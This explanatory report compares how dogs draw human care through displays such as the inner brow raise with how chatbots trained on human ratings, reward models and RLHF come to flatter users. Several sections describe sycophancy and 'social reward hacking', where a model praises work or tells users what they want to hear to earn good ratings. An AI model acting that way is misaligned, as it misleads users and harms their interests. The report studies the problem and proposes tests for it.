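# What dogs' use of human social cues suggests about AI systems trained on human approval

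## What do dogs and systems trained on human approval have in common?

Dogs depend on human care, and human ratings shape much of how AI chatbots talk. A dog that gazes at someone eating dinner may get some of the food. A chatbot that opens its reply by praising a user's business plan may get a thumbs-up, which its developer may use to train the next version. In both cases a person has rewarded a display, meaning any look, sound, posture or phrase that another party can react to. The person may reward the display even if the dog isn't hungry or the plan isn't good.

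Biologists and psychologists have studied how dogs get people to care for them, and their work raises questions about AI models whose training also depends on pleasing people.

### The caregiving response and the infant schema

Domestication is the change a species undergoes over many generations of living alongside people, as the animals that suit that life leave more offspring. Dogs were the first domesticated animals. *Human-directed sociability in the domestic dog* (Boada and Wirobski, 2025) gives estimates of between 15,000 and 33,000 years ago for when the process began. Boada and Wirobski expect it to have produced a friendlier animal whether wolves first came to scavenge or people first took in pups.

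A friendlier animal could draw on the human caregiving response, the tendency to feed, protect and comfort whatever shows infant-like or needy features. The features that tend to trigger this response are called the infant schema. The Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz described it in 1943 as the *Kindchenschema*, which most researchers translate as "baby schema". Kawaguchi and Waller (2024), in *Lorenz's classic 'baby schema'*, went back to the German text and found a longer list than most later papers use: a relatively large head, a domed forehead, large eyes set low in the skull, short thick limbs, a rounded body, soft elastic skin and chubby cheeks. Lorenz later added clumsy movement. The small nose and mouth that later writers usually include appear in his drawing but not in his list.

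Lorenz's drawing pairs heads that people find lovable (a child, a jerboa, a Pekinese dog and a robin) with related heads that they don't (a man, a hare, a hound and a golden oriole). Only the human pair contrasts young with old; the Pekinese is a grown dog. So even in the original version, people respond to the shape of a head, whether or not its owner is young or needs anything.

Experiments support this, at least for faces. In *Baby schema in human and animal faces induces cuteness perception*, Borgi, Cogliati-Dezza and colleagues (2014) resized the features in photographs of people, dogs and cats to make a more infantile and a less infantile version of each face. British children aged three to six looked longer at the more infantile versions, and the changes also affected how cute they rated the faces. Human infants have wider eyes relative to their faces than adults do, but in the study's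 sample of dogs, eye width averaged about 12 per cent of face width in both puppies and adults. Enlarging a dog's eyes therefore makes it look more like a human baby without making it look more like a puppy.

Lorenz thought the caregiving response was innate, but the evidence is mixed. Kawaguchi and Waller cite one experiment in which babies aged three and a half and six months looked longer at adult faces than at infant faces, and studies of older children differ by several years on when a preference for infants appears. It seems safest to treat the response as a common tendency and leave its origin open.

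*Paedomorphic Facial Expressions Give Dogs a Selective Advantage* (2013) found that shelter dogs that often raised their inner brows found homes sooner. This movement makes the eyes look larger and produces "puppy dog eyes". The finding is a correlation, and something else about those dogs could explain it. *Dogs hijack the human bonding pathway* (MacLean and Hare, 2015) proposed, as an idea still to be tested, that dogs may simply have had to mimic the features that draw care towards human children.

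### How training on human feedback works

A large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, first learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. This training alone produces a poor assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows one such model continuing a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model gives the right name, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, a gambling law and other fragments of internet text. Developers make the model usable with further rounds of training, together called post-training.

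Training on human feedback means adjusting a model towards answers that people rate highly or prefer. Its main form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first show the model many examples of questions with good answers, until it reliably answers instead of rambling. Raters then compare two answers to a question and pick the better one, and the developers collect many of these choices. OpenAI used about 33,000 questions at this step for InstructGPT, a 2022 model whose training method became standard.

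Human raters are too slow to judge every answer a model produces in training, so the developer uses their choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. The reward model gives each answer a single score. The language model then answers new questions, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. This repeats many times, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

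Developers train models on human approval because much of what people want from an answer can't be checked against an answer key. Lambert gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. Someone can prefer one, but neither is correct. In another of his examples, a person is panicking about a presentation the next day. A blunt reply and a warm reply give roughly the same advice, and RLHF moves models towards the warm one. That is fine, since most people in a panic would prefer the warm reply, and it may well help them more.

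But a rater's choice records only that one answer seemed better than the other. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often incorrect, and that both answers may be wrong. Raters can therefore reward sycophancy, which is telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Lambert lists sycophancy among the biases that models pick up from raters' preferences, and says it reflects human tendencies that the people who write raters' instructions often fail to anticipate. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes excessive flattery and agreement as by-products of training models to maximise users' approval.

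The same praise can be fair for a good business plan and sycophantic for a hopeless one, so a rater who has not worked through the plan has no way to tell whether the praise is sycophantic.

### What the two processes share

The processes that shape dogs and AI systems trained on human approval both keep behaviour that draws a favourable human response. When a look gets a dog fed, the dog is likely to use it again. If the look also helps dogs to survive and breed, and pups can inherit it, more dogs in the next generation will have it. When a style of answer gets high scores, the model produces more of it. Neither process includes a separate check on whether the response was deserved, so the look is reinforced even if the dog had eaten an hour before, and a model's highly rated praise for a plan is reinforced even if the plan was hopeless.

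Only the person can check whether the dog is hungry or the answer is good. An owner can look at the food bowl, and a rater can run the code or look up the claim. When people do this, both processes should favour dogs that are really hungry and answers that are really good. When checking is slow, tedious or beyond the person's knowledge, a dog can be rewarded for looking hungry and an answer for looking good. What gets rewarded therefore depends heavily on the habits of evaluators. In this report, evaluators are all the people whose judgements of a model's output developers use to train, test or choose the model, including ordinary users who click thumbs up or thumbs down.

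Human approval was one of several pressures on dogs, which also had to survive disease, cold and other dogs. Models are also shaped by more than approval, and approval's share of the total pressure on them has changed.

### How much of current training rests on approval

In early 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, RLHF was the main focus of post-training. In the September 2026 version of his book, Lambert calls it just one part of the process. The largest addition has been training on checkable answers, where a program compares a maths answer with the known solution or runs the model's code to see whether it works. Some developers use only this method for reinforcement learning. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose reinforcement learning used only questions that could be checked automatically, so its developers did not need a reward model and avoided the noise it would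 have introduced.

AI graders have taken over much of the rest. In the simplest arrangement, another language model picks the better of two answers, as a human rater would. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while an AI comparison costs less than a cent. In a newer arrangement, described in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a rubric breaks the quality of an answer into explicit criteria, an AI judge assesses each one, and the training program combines the results into a score. The paper notes that this method depends strongly on the quality of the judge.

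These methods are used for roughly different subjects. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds checkable rewards cheaper and less subjective for mathematics and code, and rubrics most useful for things like partial credit, safety or the quality of an explanation. According to *JudgmentBench* (2026), preferences and rubrics are the two dominant kinds of feedback where no automatic check exists. Comments on a short story, advice about a quarrel and comfort after a bad day all lack such a check. So the shift to checkable answers, though large, has probably helped least in the conversations where flattery is most likely.

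Nobody outside the leading companies knows how much of their newest models' training relies on human approval. Lambert says that the balance between human and AI preferences in these models is unknown, and that the companies still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. Published training recipes combine different kinds of feedback. For example, the final stage of training for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025, used both checkable problems and preference-based reward models.

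The name of a method can also mislead. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published post-training recipe, includes a stage called RLHF, but its developers collected no new human judgements for that stage. They used an existing, freely available reward model to score every answer, and they warn that a higher score does not always mean a better response.

Human taste still shapes such a pipeline, if only indirectly. A reward model reproduces whatever the comparisons in its training data favoured, and those comparisons usually come from people or from AI graders that themselves learned from people. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human judgements are noisier than AI judgements but less biased. If that is right, an AI grader that favours confident or flattering prose will reward it more consistently than a group of people would.

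### Selection, learning and understanding

Suppose a dog gazes at a person and gets food. The gaze could have three different explanations, and much confusion about dogs and AI comes from mixing them up.

One way human care shapes dogs is through selection over generations. Dogs whose inherited tendencies drew more care left more pups and passed those tendencies on. Individual dogs don't have to learn anything for this to happen. *Evolution of facial muscle anatomy in dogs* (2019) gives this explanation for the inner brow raise, which may elicit a caregiving response and so favour the animals that inherit it. The title of a later study, *Coyotes can do 'puppy dog eyes' too* (2024), suggests that the movement is not unique to dogs.

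Both selection and learning within a lifetime can shape how a dog behaves toward people. In an experiment that Boada and Wirobski describe, dogs gazed longer than wolves at a person's face when food was in sight but out of reach. The dogs were pets and the wolves were captive animals, so the dogs may simply have learned that gazing at people brings food. Upbringing is unlikely to fully explain how dogs behave toward people, though, since one study of dogs and wolves with similar lives still found that the wolves spent less time in contact with a familiar human.

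The explanation that owners tend to reach for is understanding: the dog gazes because it grasps what its gaze does to the person. This is much harder to establish. Researchers look for audience effects, changes in behaviour that depend on whether someone is present or paying attention. 'Puppy Dog Eyes' placeholder

 

*'Puppy Dog Eyes' Are Associated With Eye Movements, Not Communication* (2021) treats audience effects as a sign that an expression serves to communicate. Its introduction distinguishes a signal, which exists because of its effect on those who receive it, from a cue, which others can read but which did not arise for that purpose. Even a clear audience effect would not establish understanding, because a dog could learn by trial and error that a look is rewarded only when somebody is facing it.

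Training a model most closely resembles a dog's learning within its lifetime. The model produces an answer, the answer is scored, and the model changes a little. Lambert traces the term "reward" to the study of animal behaviour and operant conditioning, in which the consequences of an action make it more or less frequent.

The comparison is not exact, because some of what developers do looks more like breeding. They generate several answers and train the model on the best ones, and they choose between versions of the model. To a user, a finished chatbot's flattery also resembles an inherited trait, because other people's ratings formed the habit before the user's first conversation.

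Training of this kind does not require understanding, though it does not rule it out. Kirk and colleagues note that researchers still dispute how far language models can represent what other people believe, but their worry about "social reward hacking" does not depend on the answer. They use the term for an AI's use of social cues to earn short-term rewards, such as good ratings, in ways that harm a user's long-term well-being. They suspect it is most troubling when neither the system nor the user intends it.

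The comparison with dogs suggests hypotheses about AI models but is not evidence about them, because similar processes can produce different results. If human approval can make a display more common among dogs even when it carries no information about what they need, then training a model on human preferences may make it praise work more often, even when the work doesn't merit it. A researcher could test this by giving the same good and bad business plans to a model before and after preference training and counting the compliments. If praise increased only for the good plans, the hypothesis would have failed.

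*Correction for the editor: delete the stray bracketed placeholder that precedes the mention of the 2021 "Puppy Dog Eyes" study, and this line; the text should run straight on there.*

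## How did dogs come to draw on human caregiving?

Whether human approval ever shaped dogs' displays depends partly on how dogs came to live with people, which happened long before written records. Researchers have proposed several accounts, some of which are compatible. For example, people could have adopted the first wolf pups, and breeding could still have changed the pups' descendants. But the accounts disagree about whether people's preferences gave dogs their appealing displays or people responded to displays the animals already had, and that matters for the comparison with AI.

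### Scavengers or adopted pups

For many years, the dominant account was that wolves tamed themselves. They came to hunters' camps for scraps, and those least afraid of people ate best and raised the most pups, so the wolves around camps grew bolder over the generations. People only later noticed that these animals made good guards or hunting partners and started to feed them. *Commensalism or Cross-Species Adoption?* (Serpell, 2021) traces the account to Konrad Lorenz, the zoologist who described the infant schema, who told a version with jackals instead of wolves in a popular 1953 book. If the account is right, dogs' puppyish looks would have appeared after boldness, probably as a by-product of selection against fear and aggression, and people need not have found them endearing.

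Serpell thinks people left too little food for wolves to live on. During the last Ice Age, by the estimates he cites, people lived at densities of 2 to 12 per 100 square kilometres, while a wolf needs about three kilograms of high-protein food a day to breed successfully. He allows one possible exception, the large piles of mammoth bones at some sites in Central and Eastern Europe, but people may have collected those bones for building. He also doubts that hunters left much meat behind. The Koyukon of central Alaska, for instance, store meat where scavengers can't defile it.

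His other objection is that fearless wolves are dangerous. A tame animal seeks people's company, so one that has only stopped running away from them is not yet tame. In Algonquin Park in Canada, campers fed wolves for weeks or months, and between 1987 and 2000 four of those wolves attacked people on five occasions. The argument from food seems the strongest of the three, because Koyukon customs are weak evidence about Ice Age Europe and people might have tolerated some risk from wolves that warned them of greater dangers.

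Serpell prefers the view that people took wolf pups from the wild and raised them. Francis Galton suggested something similar in 1865, after collecting travellers' reports of pet-keeping among indigenous peoples around the world. *The human-initiated model of wolf domestication* (2023) develops the idea with evidence from Aboriginal Australia, where people raised dingo pups. On this account, the caregiving response was there from the start, and wolves did not have to evolve anything to trigger it because their pups were already small, big-headed and helpless.

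Wolves raised by people can come to seek contact with a human caregiver, even though they aren't domesticated. At the Wolf Science Center in Austria, staff take wolf and dog pups from their mothers in the first week of life and stay with them day and night for four to five months. In *Life experience rather than domestication accounts for dogs’ increased oxytocin release*, Wirobski, Range and colleagues (2021) offered ten of these wolves five minutes of petting at the fence. All ten came to the woman who had raised them and spent an average of 73 per cent of the time in contact with her. With a woman they knew but who hadn't raised them, three stayed away and the average fell to 32 per cent. Dogs with the same upbringing averaged 88 per cent with the woman who had raised them and 69 per cent with the acquaintance. The overall difference between the species was not statistically significant,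 though the wolves varied much more among themselves with the acquaintance.

But raising a wolf pup changes only that animal. For pet wolves to become dogs, tame wolves also had to breed with one another near people for many generations. Tame dingoes often went back to the bush when they matured, so the adoption account has to explain why wolves stayed. *A new future for dog breeding* (2025) still presents both the adoption and scavenging accounts, while noting recent objections to the latter.

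### Breeding or upbringing

However the association began, dogs today get on with people more easily than most wolves do. Brian Hare and Michael Tomasello's *Human-like social skills in dogs?* (2005) starts from dogs' ability to follow pointing. If someone hides food under one of two cups and points to it, a dog will usually go to the correct cup. Even puppies can do this, while great apes manage it only after long experience with people.

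Hare and Tomasello proposed that domestication favoured animals with little fear or aggression. MacLean and Hare describe the result as an easygoing dog that could deal with people much as it would deal with other dogs. On this view, dogs' social skill was a by-product of a change in temperament. The best support for the idea came from foxes that researchers in Siberia had bred for decades purely for tameness. In 2005, Hare and colleagues reported that kits from this line followed human gestures about as well as dog puppies did.

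Wirobski and colleagues also describe a more specific proposal, which concerns two genes. Dogs carry variants of these genes that wolves lack, and in people the same genes play a part in Williams-Beuren syndrome, which often makes people unusually sociable. The variants may make dogs keener on company. Neither proposal requires people to have preferred dogs with a particular kind of face.

Monique Udell, Nicole Dorey and Clive Wynne put more weight on a dog's life experience. In their account, an animal must first meet people early enough to accept them as companions. It then learns which human movements tend to bring food. Wolves can do both, and in 2008 the researchers reported that hand-raised wolves could outperform dogs at following a person's pointing.

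Raising wolves and dogs in the same way can test the two views. Much of the difference between them should remain if breeding caused it, and most should disappear if upbringing did. MacLean and Hare accept that heavily socialised wolves can follow human gestures, so their case rests on puppies, which do so with much less practice. The strength of that case depends on how little practice puppies have really had, and by eight weeks old, a puppy in a breeder's kitchen has already seen somebody's hand bring hundreds of meals.

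### Pets as social parasites

In *Why Do People Love Their Pets?* (1997), the psychologist John Archer pointed out that keeping pets is puzzling in evolutionary terms, because pets take food, time and affection that people could have given to their own relatives. He argued that pets are social parasites, rather like cuckoos. A reed warbler feeds a cuckoo chick because the chick's gape and calls set off the warbler's parental behaviour. On Archer's account, people feed pets because pets set off responses that evolved for human relationships, above all those between parents and children.

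The claim that dogs are parasites on human caregiving assumes that people lose by caring for them, which is disputable. It does not assume that dogs intend to exploit people, any more than cuckoo chicks intend to exploit the birds that feed them. It predicts that pets have features that trigger human parental responses, and that people respond to those features whether or not they get anything useful in return.

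Cats may be a clearer example than dogs of animals drawing on human caregiving. *Paedomorphic Facial Expressions Give Dogs a Selective Advantage*, by Bridget Waller and colleagues, cites research on a type of purr that appears to get cats more care by mimicking a human baby's cry.

Hal Herzog, another psychologist, replied to accounts of this kind in *Biology, Culture, and the Origins of Pet-Keeping* (2014), arguing that pet-keeping varies too much across cultures for a purely biological explanation. In many societies people keep dogs but don't treat them as companions. Even within one country, breeds go in and out of fashion over a decade or so, much as babies' names do, which is too fast to be explained by changes in the human caregiving response.

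Herzog's point counts heavily against the idea that big-eyed animals automatically trigger parental care, but less against the idea that people share a tendency to care for them, which custom can encourage or suppress. People who keep their dogs outdoors and never stroke them may still find puppies appealing. If so, Archer's account could explain why pets can attract care, and Herzog's could explain why the amount varies so much from place to place.

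None of this shows that dogs' features evolved because people responded to them. To show that, researchers need a feature that dogs have and their wild relatives lack, and evidence that it made people treat dogs better. For a while, the inner brow raise seemed to meet both conditions.

### Brow raises and time in the shelter

Waller and colleagues used adoption from shelters as a proxy for selection by people over thousands of years. They filmed 29 dogs at four English shelters, limiting the sample to bull breeds so that breed differences would not hide other effects. An experimenter walked up to each kennel, held out a hand and stood there for two minutes. The team then counted the dog's facial movements, using a system that codes each one by the muscle that produces it, and recorded how many days the dog waited for a home. They excluded two dogs that had waited unusually long, leaving 27.

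Dogs that raised their inner brows more often left sooner. The team fitted a curve to the data, in which x is the number of brow raises in the two minutes:

days in the shelter = 114.12 × x^(−0.515)

On this curve, a dog with five brow raises would wait about 50 days, a dog with ten about 35, and a dog with fifteen about 28. Each additional raise shortens the wait by less. Dogs that wagged their tails more, which most people would take for friendliness, waited longer. Waller and colleagues suggested that adopters may have been choosing an infant-like face over better evidence of temperament. They did not measure whether the dogs made good pets, so this is a guess.

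The result is also statistically fragile. The researchers tested twelve variables against waiting time, so there was a fair chance that at least one would look significant by luck. A common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives about 0.004 here. The brow raise had a p-value of 0.008, above that threshold. Waller and colleagues said that nothing in their table would remain significant after the correction and asked readers to treat the findings as exploratory.

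Even if the correlation is real, its cause is uncertain. The researchers filmed the dogs with an experimenter, not with the people who adopted them. Brow raises tend to accompany eye movements, so a dog that often looks up at visitors may also raise its brows often, and visitors may like the attention. Waller and colleagues add that a brow raise resembles a sad human expression and exposes more of the white of the eye. Adopters could have responded to either of those rather than to the larger-looking eyes.

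*Evolution of facial muscle anatomy in dogs*, by Juliane Kaminski, Waller and others, discusses the shelter study and notes that selection through adoption continues today only if the rehomed dogs can still breed. Many shelters neuter dogs to prevent this.

### A muscle in dogs but not in wolves

If people had favoured dogs that raised their brows over thousands of years, dogs' faces might differ from wolves'. Kaminski and colleagues dissected the heads of four grey wolves and six dogs, including a Labrador, a chihuahua and a Siberian husky. The faces were much alike except around the eyes. Dogs typically had a separate small muscle that lifts the inner brow, while the wolves had only a few fibres or a small tendon in its place. A second muscle, which pulls the outer corner of the eye towards the ear, was generally thinner in the wolves, and one wolf lacked it.

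In the study's summary, the researchers describe the brow muscle as "uniformly present" in dogs, but they report in a note to the results table that they couldn't find it in the husky. One husky proves little, though it was one of the six dogs in the study. Huskies belong to an older group of breeds that is closer to wolves than many others.

The team also compared how 27 dogs in British shelters and nine wolves in two animal parks moved their inner brows while a stranger filmed each animal for about two minutes. The median dog raised its inner brows ten times and the median wolf twice. Coders graded each movement from A, the faintest, to E, the strongest. Dogs and wolves did not differ significantly in grade A movements, but only dogs produced grades D and E.

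Kaminski and colleagues concluded that people, perhaps without noticing, had cared more for dogs that made the movement, and that this had shaped the muscle. The behavioural comparison alone can't show that, because the shelter dogs lived in kennels and the wolves lived in groups in parks. A dog that depends on passing strangers for company has more reason to look up at them. The anatomy is better evidence, because life in a kennel is unlikely to give a dog a new muscle.

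The researchers offered several possible explanations for the movement. Raised eyebrows make the eyes look bigger, and they also help mark important words in human conversation, so people may have liked dogs that seemed to be taking part. Mobile brows could also be a side effect of selecting dogs that attended to people. The researchers proposed studying the tame Siberian foxes to find out whether breeding for tameness would be enough to produce them.

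There was a more basic gap in the argument. When two species differ, the comparison alone can't show which of them changed.

### Why the coyotes matter

For *Coyotes can do ‘puppy dog eyes’ too*, Patrick Cunningham and colleagues dissected ten coyotes from Texas and one dog for comparison. All ten coyotes had a well-developed brow muscle, similar in size and position to the dog's. Coyotes sometimes interbreed with dogs, so the team also tested the coyotes' DNA. They got usable results from four animals and found no significant dog ancestry, though these four had 21 to 68 per cent red wolf ancestry.

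Other anatomists had already described the muscle in African wild dogs. In the family tree, the ancestors of African wild dogs branched off first and coyotes later, about a million years ago. Grey wolves and domestic dogs are each other's closest living relatives. If the common ancestor of all four lacked the muscle, African wild dogs, coyotes and domestic dogs must each have gained it separately. If the ancestor had it, a single loss in grey wolves explains the pattern. One loss is simpler than three gains, so Cunningham and colleagues concluded that dogs had probably inherited the muscle and wolves had lost it.

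A smaller study, *Raising an Eye at Facial Muscle Morphology in Canids* (Sexton, Diogo and colleagues, 2024), points the same way. The researchers dissected two dogs, three coyotes and five foxes. They found both eye muscles in the coyotes, although the brow muscle was hard to make out in one animal. In the red and grey foxes, the muscles seemed to be missing or were indistinguishable from the ring of muscle around the eye. Because foxes are more distant relatives of dogs, the age of the brow muscle remains uncertain, but the findings do not support the idea that only dogs have it. Sexton and colleagues suggest that the muscles may be linked to living in groups or may simply help animals to see.

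If dogs had gained a muscle after they began to live with people, something in that life would probably have favoured it, and human preference would be an obvious candidate. But if dogs merely kept a muscle that their ancestors had, there may be nothing to explain in dogs. The question would then be why wolves lost it, which people's fondness for puppy dog eyes doesn't help to explain.

If wolves lost the muscle, they would raise their brows less than dogs do, so the medians of ten and two fit Cunningham's explanation as well as Kaminski's.

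Human preference may still have played a part. People could have favoured dogs that used the muscle more, or human care could have stopped it from dwindling as it did in wolves. Cunningham and colleagues say they can't completely rule out a role for communication with people. Dogs also descend from wolf populations that have since died out, and nobody knows whether those wolves had the muscle. If they had already lost it, dogs must have regained it, and the case for human selection would be much stronger. And four animals from Alaska and Michigan are weak evidence that grey wolves in general lack the muscle, especially as wolves around the Great Lakes have a history of interbreeding with other species.

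Researchers could test some of this by filming coyotes in front of a stranger, as Kaminski's team filmed dogs and wolves. If captive coyotes raised their brows as strongly and as often as dogs do, there would be little left for human selection to explain. Researchers could also examine the Siberian foxes, which are a colour form of the red fox, a species in which Sexton and colleagues found no clear brow muscle. If the tame line had a well-developed one, that would suggest that breeding for tameness can produce the muscle without anyone choosing foxes for their faces.

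### The oxytocin loop

The other well-known evidence concerns oxytocin, a hormone that mammals release during birth and nursing and that helps mother and infant bond. In *Oxytocin-gaze positive loop and the coevolution of human-dog bonds* (2015), Miho Nagasawa and colleagues proposed that dogs and their owners raise each other's oxytocin by looking into each other's eyes. In their account, the dog's gaze raises the owner's oxytocin, so the owner strokes and talks to the dog more, which raises the dog's oxytocin and keeps it gazing.

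In the first of two experiments, 30 owners spent half an hour with their dogs, and researchers measured oxytocin in the urine of both before and after the session. Owners whose dogs gazed at them most had the largest increases, and the dogs' increases correlated with their owners'. The researchers ran the same session with hand-raised wolves and the people who had raised them, and did not find this pattern.

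In the second experiment, the team gave a new group of dogs oxytocin through the nose. Female dogs then gazed at their owners for longer, and the owners' oxytocin rose even though they had received none. Male dogs showed no effect. This experiment is better evidence than the first that gaze causes the hormone to rise, because the researchers changed the dogs' oxytocin and measured what followed. But it included no wolves, so it can't show that the loop arose during domestication. That claim rests on the comparison with wolves in the first experiment.

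MacLean and Hare discussed the study in the same issue of *Science*, under the headline that dogs "hijack" the human bonding pathway. They meant that a feedback loop that evolved between mothers and children now also runs between people and another species, provided the findings "stand the test of time". Kaminski and colleagues later repeated the "hijack" phrase when they introduced their work on the brow muscle.

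Within months, Fiset and Plourde (2015) published a commentary on the study, *Oxytocin-Gaze Positive Loop and the Coevolution of Human-Dog Bonds*, pointing out that all the dogs were adults. Some dogs and owners might have learned to gaze at each other because it felt good, with no evolution involved. That would help explain why only the long-gazing dogs and their owners showed the oxytocin increase, which is odd if domestication gave the loop to dogs in general. Fiset and Plourde suggested testing puppies, and dogs with their own mothers. They were also astonished that at least one member of the research team had taken part with his own two dogs.

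Kekecs, Szollosi and colleagues (2016) re-examined the data in another commentary with the same title, *Oxytocin-gaze positive loop and the coevolution of human–dog bonds*. They noticed that 82 per cent of the dog owners were women, against 55 per cent of the wolf owners. Oxytocin rose in women with either animal, but stayed level or fell slightly in men. The owner's sex made more difference (p = 0.054) than whether the animal was a dog or a wolf (p = 0.66). The effect of sex just missed the usual threshold for significance, so it is a serious but unestablished alternative explanation. Dog owners and wolf owners also started the session with different oxytocin levels, which could have left one group less room for an increase.

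Another problem with the original analysis is that Nagasawa's team inferred a difference between dog and wolf owners from finding a significant link between gaze and oxytocin only in dog owners. A link can miss significance simply because the group is small. The team should have tested whether the link was stronger in one group than in the other, which statisticians call an interaction. When Kekecs and colleagues ran that test, they found no significant difference between the dog and wolf groups, in either the owners or the animals.

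The study included only 11 wolves, too few to reliably detect a link between gaze and oxytocin. Kekecs and colleagues calculated that even if the link were as strong in wolves as it was in dogs, a sample of 11 would miss it 71 per cent of the time. If the link is as strong as reported in dogs and absent in wolves, researchers would need 44 of each animal to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. Because 44 tame wolves would be hard to find, the team suggested measuring the same 11 four times each.

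The reanalysis shows that the experiment's results leave open whether dogs and wolves are alike, so the claim that the loop evolved during domestication lost most of its support.

### Later oxytocin studies

Later researchers have had trouble finding even the basic rise in oxytocin. Marshall-Pescini, Schaebs and colleagues (2019), in *The Role of Oxytocin in the Dog–Owner Relationship*, tested 20 dogs with their owners, all women. In one session the owner stroked her dog, talked to it and looked into its eyes for 15 minutes. In others, an acquaintance did the same, the owner stroked the dog with an artificial hand while facing away, or the owner cuddled a furry toy dog and ignored the real one. None of the sessions reliably changed oxytocin levels in the dogs or the owners. Oxytocin rose by more than a tenth in eight of the 20 dogs after the owner cuddled them, and in eight of the 20 after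 they watched her cuddle the toy.

A null result like this may reflect poor measurement. Marshall-Pescini and colleagues note that dogs don't usually empty their bladders completely, so older urine can dilute any change. They also found that the same samples gave different readings after months in a freezer. But of the four published studies they reviewed that measured dogs' urinary oxytocin before and after contact with a person, only one found a consistent increase, and it had nine dogs. They warned that journals may have favoured positive results.

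Saliva studies have had more positive results. *A Scoping Review on Salivary Oxytocin and Vasopressin Measurement in the Dog* (De Santis, Soncin and colleagues, 2025) found that oxytocin rose in all three studies in which people, familiar or unfamiliar, petted, talked to or played with dogs for five to ten minutes under controlled conditions. In one of these studies, however, it fell in dogs that resisted the saliva sponge or didn't relax when stroked. Other studies found no change in dogs during a 30-minute walk or in therapy dogs at work. The review also reports that different laboratory methods give very different readings. Pleasant contact probably does raise oxytocin in many dogs, but a rise with strangers is poor evidence of a special bond, and these studies don't show whether wolves respond the same way.

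The most direct test of the domestication claim is the Austrian experiment by Wirobski and colleagues, because their wolves and dogs had been raised in the same way. The researchers measured oxytocin in urine from 10 wolves and 11 dogs after petting and a short training session, after food alone, and after rest. More petting was not associated with higher oxytocin in either species, and levels were highest after food. Oxytocin did not change in the women who did the petting either.

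The same team then tested ten pet dogs. Those that spent longer in contact with their owners had higher oxytocin afterwards, but the team found no such link for contact with an acquaintance. Wirobski and colleagues concluded that life as a pet, not domestication, accounts for the hormone's release. This supports Udell, Dorey and Wynne's emphasis on upbringing.

The conclusion is reasonable, but the evidence is modest. The groups were small, and the researchers studied touch, whereas Nagasawa's claim was about gaze. The pet dogs also differed from the others in more than upbringing, since half were neutered.

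Wirobski and colleagues found one difference between their dogs and wolves that upbringing does not easily explain. The dogs yawned, shook themselves or licked their lips 1.4 times a minute during contact, compared with 0.5 times for the wolves. Researchers often treat these movements as signs of stress, but the dogs that made them did not have more stress hormone. The team suggested that the dogs were being submissive and that people may have bred dogs to defer to them. Wynne, however, doubts that dogs are more compliant than wolves and describes people's position over them as "super-dominance", according to *Our Canine Connection* (2021).

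Nagasawa, Ogawa and colleagues (2017), in *Intranasal Oxytocin Treatment Increases Eye-Gaze Behavior toward the Owner*, gave the oxytocin nasal spray to dogs of ancient Japanese breeds, which are genetically closer to wolves than European breeds are. These dogs gazed more at their owners too. The result strengthens the case that oxytocin affects how dogs look at people, but the experiment included no wolves, so it doesn't show when the effect arose. Tops, Huijbregts and Buisman-Pijlman (2018), in a commentary of the same title, noted that two strangers were in the room to make the situation more stressful. A nervous dog might look to its owner for protection, in which case its gaze would have more to do with coping than with affection.

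### What people did and did not shape

The evidence that people respond to dogs' faces is much stronger than the evidence that their responses shaped how those faces evolved. The experiments with resized photographs could have had the same results even if large eyes had never benefited any dog. The claim that dogs evolved a face to win human care also needs evidence about their evolutionary history, and the two best-known pieces of that evidence have weakened. The brow muscle is probably older than dogs. The oxytocin loop may exist in some pairs of dogs and owners, but nobody has shown that wolves raised as pets would lack it.

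The inner brow raise may therefore be a cue rather than a signal. If dogs inherited the muscle from wild ancestors and raise their brows mainly when they move their eyes, then people read sadness or infancy into a movement that arose for other reasons. Archer's parasitism account would then be partly right, because dogs would benefit from a response that evolved for children, but the brow raise would not have evolved to exploit it.

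Selection during domestication very likely changed dogs' temperament. The tame foxes show how quickly breeding can do this, and the genetic differences between dogs and wolves fit the idea. Temperament also matters for care, since people find it easier to live with an animal that doesn't bite and comes when strangers call. But breeding friendlier animals is different from breeding animals that merely look as if they need something.

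The brow raise is therefore a better example of people rewarding an existing display than of approval creating a new one. Language models similarly learn from text containing a great deal of flattery before training on human feedback begins, so raters can reinforce flattery just by preferring answers that contain it.

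## Do dogs aim their signals at people, and can they mislead them?

Even if dogs inherited the inner brow raise from wild ancestors, they might still direct it at people. To distinguish this from brows that simply move with the eyes, researchers test whether dogs raise their brows more when someone is watching, which is called an audience effect.

### How to test for an audience effect

Researchers put a dog in the same situation twice, once with a person watching and once without, and count how often it makes a display such as whining. A dog that whines purely from frustration should whine just as much when no one is watching. If it whines more when the person is watching, frustration alone can't explain the whining.

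But a dog may act differently around a person for reasons other than being seen. People excite dogs, and an excited dog may move its face more whether or not anyone can see it. A person also gives the dog something to look at, which changes where it looks. Even an experiment that controls for both effects can't show that the dog understands that the person sees it, since the dog may only have learned when displays bring rewards.

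Kaminski, Hynds and colleagues (2017), in *Human attention affects facial expressions in domestic dogs*, used food to separate the effect of human attention on dogs' faces from that of excitement. They tested 24 pet dogs in Leipzig. Each dog stood on a short lead a metre from a woman who either faced it or turned her back, and who either displayed a treat or held her hands in the same position without one. She stood still for two minutes and looked at a fixed spot on the wall, without seeking eye contact. If dogs' faces merely expressed excitement, the treat should have changed them too.

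The dogs raised their inner brows a little over twice as often when the woman faced them (p < 0.0001), and they also made more noise. They showed their tongues slightly more as well (p = 0.024). The treat had no measurable effect on their faces. The team tested nine facial movements, and the brow result would still be significant after the correction that left the shelter study without a significant result, but the tongue result would not.

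The woman's orientation very probably changed the dogs' facial expressions, but it is less clear why. A human face may excite a dog more than a treat does, and Kaminski and colleagues took no bodily measures of excitement. They also accepted that the dogs might have had a hardwired or learned response to seeing a face.

### Brow raises without a person

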